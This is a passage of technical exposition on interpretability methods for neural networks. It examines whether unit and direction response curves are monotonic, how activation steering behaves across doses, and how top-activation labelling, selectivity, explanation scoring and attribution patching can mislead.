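The best-known unit with an apparently steady meaning is the "sentiment neuron", described by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, which processes text step by step and carries its activations forward, only to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. On film reviews, the distribution of activations for this unit, one of 4,096, had two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

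Radford and colleagues also showed that the unit affects the network's predictions. The network generated positive reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and negative reviews when they fixed it at −1, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. The unit therefore passes both of Freiesleben's tests, coactivation and functional role. But an experiment with only two values cannot detect a hump between them, so it does not establish that the unit's response curve is monotonic.

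Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how much the unit matters. They trained classifiers on the network's activations with and without it:

| Units given to the classifier | Film reviews | Single sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.77% | 91.87% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 91.46% | 88.52% |

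On the single sentences, classifiers that used 100 random units usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone, so the network evidently stores information about sentiment in many units. This is consistent with the sentiment neuron having a steady effect, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from a separate classifier, not from the network that predicts the text. Other units can carry the same information without changing what the sentiment neuron does.

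A second training run produced a sentiment neuron with the opposite sign, as expected from sign-flip symmetry. The final activations also depended heavily on the last words of a text. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 92% to 52%.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports an experiment that multiplied the activation of one unit in a modern language model by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25. Each prompt mentioned a non-capital city, such as Dallas, and required the model to name the state's capital, in this case Austin. In most examples, changing this unit alone was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The unit is unlikely to be typical, because the researchers picked the one with the highest attribution in a group associated with naming capitals.

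### Sweeps of randomly chosen units

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, come closest to measuring typical response curves in language models. They tested seven models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on prompts that asked for a fact, such as the capital of Japan. For randomly chosen units, they shifted the activation in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct token. They called a unit linear on a prompt if the correlation between shift and probability had an absolute value of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. By this standard, in six of the models 92% to 97% of the units were linear, and in Qwen2.5-7B 65% were.

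These figures suggest that sharp humps are uncommon over short ranges, although the correlations fell as the shifts became larger. A "linear" relation is also not necessarily monotonic. For example, the curve x − 0.3x² has a correlation of just over 0.95 with x between −2 and 2, but it turns downwards at x = 1.67.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the linearity arises because each unit has so little influence. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and changing one unit in a large model hardly changes the output. When they shifted many units at once, the total change was harder to predict from the individual slopes, though the correlation was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 units. The output can therefore be nearly linear in each unit but still curve when many units change together, as they do when the input changes.

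About half of the slopes were positive and half negative in every model. This could mean that half of the units always raise the correct token's probability, or that every unit raises it on half of the prompts. The split is even harder to interpret because the slope estimate multiplies the ordinary gradient by the sign of the activation. For a negative activation, a positive slope therefore means that lowering the activation further raises the probability, and the slope of a unit with a constant effect would change sign whenever its activation crossed zero.

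A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no count of how often a single unit's effect changes sign between prompts in a language model. Several recent papers measure something related:

- *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines how models choose a number from a range. The direct effect of the units it studied was almost the same for seven ranges, with average cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. With the response of later layers included, the averages fell to between 0.53 and 0.78. For the range from 21 to 40, the full effect was only about a third as large as the direct one. Later layers therefore changed the effect considerably, but complete reversals cannot have been the rule.
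- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the effects of groups of 12 units in four models. They carried over to rephrased questions but were much weaker on other question chains. This is a finding about strength and not about sign.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) counts signs, but of activations, not of effects. It compares the sign that a position in the activation vector has for a concept in isolated tokens and in running text. About 58% of positions kept their sign, and those that flipped had small activations.

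*The Signs Were Always There* also intervened on the activations. Reversing the expected signs for a concept lowered the logits of its tokens by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model, but only when the reversal covered more than about 200 to 500 positions. Forcing the activations towards their expected signs had no effect. A response curve along this combination of positions would therefore fall in the reversed direction and stay flat in the expected direction, which is monotonic but far from linear.

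### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers now look for regularity in directions instead of single units. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations, so that a higher value along a direction means more of the concept. The idea has roots in older work on word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" is similar to the difference between "man" and "woman". Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, distinguish three claims within it:

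- A simple linear classifier can read the concept from the activations.
- Moving the activations along the direction changes the output accordingly.
- Each set of activations is a sum of such directions.

The second claim is about the response curves of directions. It can hold even if single units are not monotonic, because one unit can be part of many directions. For example, a model can order numbers along a direction even if it contains units with bell-shaped responses to those numbers.

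*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* supports the hypothesis for sentiment. Across a range of models, a single direction captured most of the sentiment in a text, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Interventions on this direction confirmed that it affects the models' predictions.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, directly tested whether Llama 2 13B's answers about numeric properties, such as a person's birth year or a town's elevation, change monotonically with its activations. For each property, they recorded the model's activations for 1,000 well-known people or places and used regression to find the directions that best predicted the number in the model's answer. They then moved the activations for 100 other people or places along these directions in 80 steps, staying within the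 range of values that occurs naturally, and recorded the new answers.

The unedited model correctly answers 1902 when asked what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born. The table shows how edits along two of the directions changed its answer.

| Strength of the edit | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
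| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The year in the model's answer never moves the wrong way along the fifth direction, but it jumps from 1619 to 1888 along the first, which predicts birth years best, as the edit becomes more negative. Heinzerling and Inui measured monotonicity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the answers are in exactly the same order as the edits. The correlation was 0.98 for the fifth direction and still 0.91 for the first, so a high value does not rule out a large reversal.

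Averaged over the 100 test cases, the correlation was 0.90 for the start of a person's career, 0.88 for elevation and 0.84 for birth year. It was 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which cannot be monotonic everywhere because it jumps from 180° to −180°. These are good results for directions, but the regression selected these directions because they predict the answers. The edits also changed other properties. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for unrelated ones, so many of its directions may represent something like "a larger number" in general.

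### Steering in measured doses

If the hypothesis holds, steering should have a predictable dose-response curve. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions that asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was something it would say. Each set of questions had a target persona, such as a psychopathic one. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers steered the model towards or away from the persona at the same time. They fitted this formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer:

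log-odds = a·m + b + g·Nᵏ

m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, g and k are constants fitted to the data. A given steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples. If the log-odds start at −2 and a is 1, the probability of the persona's answer is 12% without steering, 27% at m = 1, 50% at m = 2 and 73% at m = 3. The probability follows a sigmoid as m increases, so it never changes direction.

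The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. It also worked for Qwen, Gemma and a larger Llama model. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, which could hide reversals on individual ones. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

They also restricted the main analysis to strengths at which the behaviour changes monotonically. For Llama 3.1 8B, that range was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. They tested strengths of up to 10 in both directions, and over this full range the share of answers that matched the persona rose and then fell, returning to about 50% at the extremes even with many examples in the prompt. Normalisation could explain this value. Very strong steering makes a transformer's prediction independent of the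 prompt, and a model that gives the same answer to every question matches the persona half of the time, because the persona answers "yes" to half of the questions.

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, found a similar pattern. Psychologists prime an emotional state by having people write about an event, such as a time when they felt grateful. Fan gave Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of 100 real people and, instead of having it write, steered it towards gratitude or towards a lack of control. The model then answered questionnaires on scales from 1 to 7, including a manipulation check with direct questions about the induced state and a questionnaire about a more distant attitude.

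| Steering strength | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Towards gratitude** | | | | | |
| Gratitude (manipulation check) | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Concern for others (distant) | 6.07 | 6.33 | 6.25 | 6.61 | 6.56 |
| Usable answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| **Towards lack of control** | | | | | |
| Sense of control (manipulation check) | 4.25 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
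| Desire for predictability (distant) | 5.29 | 5.28 | 5.22 | 5.20 | 4.75 |
| Usable answers | 97% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 77% |

The manipulation check moved in the expected direction at every step. Concern for others went up and down, though the two falls were within the uncertainty in the averages. The desire for predictability barely changed until the highest strength. So a steady response in one output doesn't guarantee a steady response in related ones.

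The share of answers in a usable format fell to 72% and 77% at the highest strength, so the last column covers only those answers. Fan had considered this loss of usable output when choosing the strengths. In a pilot run at 4.5, the first simulated person scored the maximum of 7 for gratitude, and then the output became unusable. Steering in the opposite direction at −2.5 lowered gratitude only from 3.85 to 3.75, so the curve was almost flat on that side.

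Neither study shows that a single token's probability changes monotonically, because that probability can rise and fall while the behaviour the token belongs to becomes steadily more common.

### Scaling a whole layer

Black and colleagues found less regular behaviour when they multiplied all the activations in a layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor. As the activations grew, the prediction for a picture of a cougar changed to "cheetah". Purely linear later layers would have multiplied every logit by that factor and left the predicted class unchanged. When the class changed, the new one was often, but not always, related to the old one. Black and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a direction can depend on how far along it the activations lie.

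The predicted class can change without any logit reversing direction. Let s be the scaling factor, and suppose that the "cougar" logit is 3s and the "cheetah" logit is 5·ReLU(s − 0.5). At s = 1 the logits are 3 and 2.5, and at s = 2 they are 6 and 7.5. Both rise, but "cheetah" rises faster and overtakes "cougar" at s = 1.25.

Black and colleagues explain changes of meaning through polytopes, the linear regions of activation space. They made three predictions.

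The first was that a direction that responds to several unrelated things passes through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning. In InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters of nearby activations had one meaning, and clusters based only on which units were on gave similar results. But most directions extracted from GPT-2's activations also had one meaning, which fits the linear representation hypothesis just as well.

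They also predicted more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For a given distance between activations, more units did switch on or off when the classes differed. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

Black and colleagues' remaining prediction, that scaling changes the predicted class mainly where the activations cross many boundaries, held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero. As the activations were scaled up, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times. Black and colleagues suggest that large activations can move a long way even when the later layers change them only slightly. The toy example shows another possible explanation, which is that one logit can overtake another within a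 single polytope. Its only boundary is at s = 0.5, but the class changes at s = 1.25.

Critics objected that such scaling takes the activations far outside their normal range, where they should not be expected to keep their meaning. Black and colleagues agree, and reply that this is why they want to find where the normal range ends. The linear representation hypothesis does not specify this limit, and their results suggest that polytope boundaries mark only the limit's lower end. Because the scaling leaves the normal range, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. The reversals in Karl Popper's birth year are more relevant because those edits stayed within that range.

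### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

A direction can also become unreliable without any artificial change to the activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and found a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A short prompt announcing "opposite day", with a few examples of reversed answers, swapped the two groups. That direction might have represented the expected answer instead of the factual one, so they fitted a new direction that worked both with and without the prompt.

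Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model an existing conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed on the correct sides of the new direction, but answers to questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), changed sides. For these questions, a high value was therefore evidence for a factual answer at the start of the conversation and evidence against one by the end. They found the same reversal in a role-play about the spiritual power of chakras, and similar changes in other model families.

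Many of these conversations were unusual, and a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The general questions remained stable, so the direction did not simply stop working. But a test on general questions alone would have missed the reversal. Steering along such a direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation, whereas the formula of Bigelow and colleagues adds the same amount to the log-odds in every context.

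## What goes wrong when strong activation is taken as evidence

Researchers usually name a hidden unit after the inputs that activate it most, then treat its activity as evidence for the matching label. Several standard methods produce these names, and each depends on an assumption about how activation relates to the label.

### Five methods applied to one unit

The earlier pair of ReLUs, z = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1), makes the logit z rise until h = 1 and fall afterwards. Suppose the activations h lie evenly between 0 and 2, and the label holds whenever z is above 0.5. That happens for h between 0.5 and 1.5, which covers half of the inputs. The activation fixes both the logit and the label exactly, but five common methods would miss this:

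| Method | Result for this unit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| View the examples that activate the unit most | h is near 2, the logit is near 0, and no example has the label | The strongest activations are typical of the rest |
| Synthesise an input that maximises the activation | h may go past 2, where the logit is negative | The relation continues in the same direction beyond ordinary inputs |
| Compare activations above 80% of the maximum with those below 20% | The average logit is 0.2 in both groups, and neither contains the label | The label is most common at one end of the range |
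| Compare average activations with and without the label | Both averages are 1 | The label shifts the average |
| Correlate activation with the logit | The correlation is 0 | The relation is roughly a straight line |

The correlation is zero because the rise and the fall cancel, as in the earlier example of a bell-shaped number unit. If the dataset contained only activations up to 1.2, the correlation would be 0.97 and the fall would be easy to overlook.

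### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Some researchers have called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same kind of object. By this standard, unit 1199 in layer fc6 of AlexNet, an image classifier, detects monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of its top 60 images. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) also measured the unit's activation on the 1,241 monarch images that AlexNet classified correctly. The activations ranged from 0 to a maximum of 95, with an average of 39. For 72 of these images the activation was exactly zero, so the network recognised those butterflies without any activity in this unit.

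A lower threshold includes more monarch images but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold that best separated the two groups, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. This percentage makes the separation look worse than it was, because only about 1 image in 580 showed a monarch. The percentage of monarch images that passed the threshold was 82 points higher than the percentage of other images that did, so a monarch image was at least 5.5 times as likely to pass. At the much higher top-60 threshold, it was about 34,000 times as likely.

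In this unit, stronger activation therefore seems to be better evidence for a monarch, with no sign of a hump. The mistake is to treat weaker activation as evidence against a monarch. Since 95% of monarchs fall below the top-60 threshold, learning that an image is below it reduces the odds that the image shows a monarch by only about 5%.

Top examples also depend on the dataset, so a name that fits a unit's top examples in one dataset can fail in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the language model BERT were about the meanings of song titles in one dataset. In another, drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with that subject. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the earlier study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four datasets.

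Activation maximisation avoids the choice of dataset by generating an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues made 100 such images for each of several thousand AlexNet units, using a generator network to keep them realistic, and asked volunteers whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% of those in fc6. Even when people agreed on an object in a hidden unit's images, that object usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

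People saw dogs in the images generated for one unit in the last convolutional layer, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that another limit of the method is that the generated image is one of many inputs that could excite the unit equally.

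### Thresholds and false alarms

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) labelled the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each unit, they collected the images that reached at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that stayed below 20%. Using a technique called concept induction, a logic program then searched about two million Wikipedia concepts for one that fitted the first group but not the second. The search used no images between the two cut-offs, so it could not find a concept specific to mid-range activations.

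The researchers tested each label on new pictures from Google Images. They accepted a label if at least 80% of the pictures retrieved with it (the targets) activated the unit, regardless of how many other pictures also did. They also reported how often the other pictures activated the unit, which many labelling studies neglect to do. The unit labelled "crosswalk" was active on 88.7% of its targets and 28.9% of the other pictures, so its activation is fairly useful evidence of a crosswalk. The unit labelled "building" was active on 89.0% of its targets and 72.3% of the other pictures, so its activation is hardly any evidence of a building.

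The study says that "active" here means at least 80% of the unit's maximum, but the figures seem to count any activation above zero. In a second set of crosswalk pictures, 43 out of 47 supposedly reached an activation of 8.72. Their average would then have to be at least 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), lists the same percentages for "building" and several other labels as activations above zero. It also counts how many non-target pictures pass higher thresholds:

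| Label | Targets above zero | Others above zero | Others above 20% of maximum | Others above 40% | Others above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Central reservation (of a road) | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper (one unit) | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper (four units together) | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

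A higher threshold removes most false alarms. But the table of results gives the share of targets only for activations above zero, so we can't tell from it how many true cases the higher thresholds would lose. Requiring several units to be active at once also helps. A skyscraper picture is 1.4 times as likely as another picture to activate the single unit in the table, but about six times as likely to activate all four units.

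Dalal and colleagues then treat the false-alarm rates as the chance that a detection is wrong. The "buffet" unit exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at this level would be wrong. But if only 1% of pictures showed a buffet, about 92% of detections would be wrong even if the unit detected every buffet. As with the monarchs, the chance that a detection is correct depends on how common the label is.

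### Class selectivity and importance

Another approach compares a unit's average activation across classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the average activation for the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is the average for all other classes. For ReLU units the index runs from 0, when the averages are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

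A unit can be highly selective for a class without responding to most of its members. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on a fifth of all monarchs and 0 on the rest, and averages 0.1 on everything else. Its average activation on monarchs is 2, so its selectivity is (2 − 0.1) / (2 + 0.1) = 0.90. Gale and colleagues tested 2,239 units in AlexNet's layer fc7 and found that 1,487 had selectivity above 0.9.

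Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to the network by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring the effect on the loss. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

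Morcos and colleagues obtained similar results with mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the class from a unit's activation, whatever the shape of the relation. The humped unit in the worked example has zero selectivity but high mutual information, so overlooked humps probably don't explain why selectivity predicts importance so poorly. They warn that studying highly selective units, or inputs that maximise a unit's activation, may be misleading. They also note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as textures.

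Removing single units is a limited test, because other units may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when researchers removed many units together, and that removing a unit after training cannot show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become, and they concluded that selectivity is harmful.

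Later results were more mixed. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Leavitt and Morcos found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances of the image. The paper itself finds that selective units matter in the first epochs of training. Selectivity may therefore help a network learn without indicating which units matter most after training.

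Frosst and Hinton explain why it is hard to judge a unit's importance from its activation. Between the first and last hidden layers, both the causes and the effects of an activation are hard to work out, partly because the effects depend on the other units in the layer, as in the XOR example. Frosst and Hinton suggest training a decision tree to imitate the network instead of explaining its decisions unit by unit. On MNIST the tree, whose decisions are easier to explain, reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for the network.

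### Scoring a written explanation by correlation

Language models can now write labels for hidden units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2, and OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 of them. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 received the 20 inputs, out of 50,000, that activated a unit most. A model then used only the written explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

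Such a score can be high even if the explanation ignores weak activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90 tokens, 2 on five tokens and 10 on another five. An explanation that predicts 10 for the last five and 0 for everything else misses half of the tokens that activate the unit, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations is still 0.98. The strong activations affect the correlation most because they are furthest from the average.

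*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which tests 18 ways of scoring explanations, gives the example of a unit that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If raters see only the three images that activate the unit, "animal" fits as well as "pet". The overlap measure used in Network Dissection also counts the animals that don't activate the unit, so it gives "pet" a perfect score of 1 and "animal" only 0.5.

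In a more general test, researchers took the correct labels for a unit and either removed half of them at random or added the same number of wrong ones. A good score should drop in both cases. Rating only the top examples never detected the extra labels. Correlation detected both changes for over 99% of units on a representative sample of inputs. But many studies of language models save money by combining top examples with a few random ones, and on such samples correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of units.

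These tests don't show whether correlation handles weak activations well. They remove labels at random from strong and weak activations, but an explanation based on top examples mostly misses the weak ones. Removing labels only from weak activations would lower the correlation far less, as the example with 100 tokens shows.

Using human raters on a representative sample is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one explanation against every image in its dataset would cost about $600. Its method cuts the cost roughly 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers statistically. This makes it practical to estimate the correlation over the whole range of activations instead of rating only the images with the highest activations.

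### Weak activations in recent work

Some recent studies still build and test explanations on the examples that activate a unit most strongly. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares explanations written from a unit's top examples with explanations written from random ones. For units that respond to text, explanations from top examples scored 0.240 and those from random examples scored 0.149. But the test examples also came from each unit's top 20, so the result shows only that top examples are better than random examples for explaining other top examples.

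Methods for explaining sparse autoencoder units increasingly sample beyond the strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for explanations that hold across a broader set of activating contexts. In one test, called detection, a language model has to pick out the texts that activate a unit, and EleutherAI draws these texts from each tenth of the activation distribution. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) scores image explanations separately for each activation range.

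But some tests called detection don't include weak activations. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use a version that compares top-activating texts with random ones. They measured the stability of four kinds of score for sparse autoencoder units in two language models. A reliability of 1 means that scores differ only because the units differ, and 0 means that the differences are all noise. When they redrew the random sample of activating examples, the reliability of the correlation score was about zero in both models, and that of the detection score was 0.18 and 0.07. Rewording the explanations mattered much less, with a reliability of 0.86 and 0.93 for the correlation score.

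The average score over all units stayed fairly stable, but a researcher who picked the ten best-explained units from one sample would find almost none of them in the top ten from another. A high score for a particular unit is therefore weak support for its label unless the score stays high on a new sample.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) find that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different from those with the highest. This is a stronger reason to examine lower activations too. Their explanations are weighted sums, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which can include concepts that activate a unit only moderately. In the crowd-sourced comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, this method produced the best explanations of image units overall. However,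 it describes what activates a unit, and even when a weighted sum describes the activation well, the unit's effect on a label can rise and then fall as the activation increases.

### What strong activations do reveal

Top examples are popular partly because they are often the clearest cases. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one unit activates most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general. Another activates most strongly on texts about the Space Shuttle, while its weaker activations include texts about other spacecraft and some unrelated texts. The paper describes this pattern as common. For such units, higher activation is better evidence for the concept the unit is named after, and the main risk is applying that name to weak activations.

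Changing the input can also confirm that a unit's name is right. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove only the object that a unit is named after. When a volcano or a steam train is removed from the picture, the activation of the unit named after it drops to almost zero. This is better evidence than the unit's top images, because the rest of the scene stays the same.

A correct description of a unit doesn't determine how the unit affects a label. Suppose h counts the faces in a picture. Predictions based on the description "number of faces" have a correlation of 1 with the unit's activation, but the "portrait" logit rises with the first face and falls with the second. Oikarinen and colleagues state that they evaluate only the relation from input to activation. Non-monotonic use of the unit by later layers doesn't make an explanation that passes their tests any less correct.

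The second relation, from activation to prediction, needs its own test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's explanations to choose which units to change in a language model. On every task except numerical expressions, this altered the model's behaviour about as much as changing randomly chosen units. Choosing units by how well their activations matched the target pattern worked much better. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of units, still hundreds of them, accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit changed the model's behaviour.

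## Measuring a unit's effect with gradients, paths and sweeps

Plotting a unit's response curve requires running the later layers many times, so most methods measure only part of the curve, such as its slope at one point or the difference between two points. If the curve changes direction, one of these measurements can indicate that the unit raises the logit while another indicates that it lowers it.

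### Five measurements of one curve

Let h be the unit's activation on some input, z(h) the logit, and h₀ a baseline activation chosen for comparison, often zero.

| Method | Question about the response curve | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steep is it at h? | dz/dh at h |
| Gradient × activation | How much would the unit contribute if the curve had this slope all the way from zero? | h · dz/dh |
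| Ablation | How much higher is it at h than at h₀? | z(h) − z(h₀) |
| Path integral | What do the slopes between h₀ and h add up to? | ∫ (dz/dt) dt, from h₀ to h |
| Sweep | How high is it at every activation? | z(t) for many values of t |

The earlier pair of ReLUs, z = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1), peaks at h = 1. With a baseline of 0, the first four methods give:

| h | Logit | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Ablation | Path integral |
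|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

At h = 0.5, all four methods indicate that the unit supports the label. At h = 1.5, the gradient is −1 because a slightly higher activation would lower the logit, but ablation gives +0.5 because removing the unit would lower the logit too. Both results are correct, but the gradient is useful for deciding whether to turn the unit up, while ablation shows whether the prediction relies on the unit. Gradient × activation is a poor estimate of either because it treats the curve as sloping downwards all the way from zero.

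At h = 2, ablation and the path integral both give 0, the same as for a unit with no connection to the logit, although the logit rises by 1 and falls back as h goes from 0 to 2. The slopes along the path are +1 and then −1, and the reversal is lost only when they are added up. The integral's running total at h = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which is the response curve. A sweep finds the same values by setting h to each activation in turn, but it needs fairly small steps to catch a reversal.

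The measured effect also depends on the baseline. The experiments on entropy neurons replaced a unit's activation with its average instead of zero. If the average is 1 in the ReLU example, ablating the unit at h = 1.5 gives an effect of −0.5 instead of +0.5.

### When a slope stands in for an intervention

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a swapped name. They then copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. This is ablation with a baseline taken from another prompt, and it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activation. According to Baroni and colleagues, this requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

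Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out when this estimate fails. For a single activation a that changes by δ, the true effect on the output z is

z(a + δ) − z(a) = δ·z′(a) + ½·δ²·z″(a) + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the logit is the humped function 4a − a², and a is patched from 1 to 4. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 × 3 = 6, but the logit falls from 3 to 0. The second derivative is −2, so the second term is ½ × 9 × (−2) = −9, and adding it to the first gives the correct change, −3. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first, here 1.5, as a reliability score. A score near or above 1 means the estimate may have the wrong sign.

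Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network above a unit was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the unit's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the activation function alone produced errors of more than 750%. The later layers therefore cause most of the error, as they do in the ReLU example. Adding the second term for the whole network takes one more backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one.

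They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
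| Gemma 2 9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot. No correction helped much on the factual task, which replaced a word with a random one. This may disturb the activations more than swapping a name does. Adding up gradients at ten points along the patch still left an error of 41% on this task in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. With enough points this sum would equal the true effect, so the gradients probably change sharply between the ten points.

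Such errors can hide important components. One attention head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated words, had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3 for flagging an estimate. In Pythia, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

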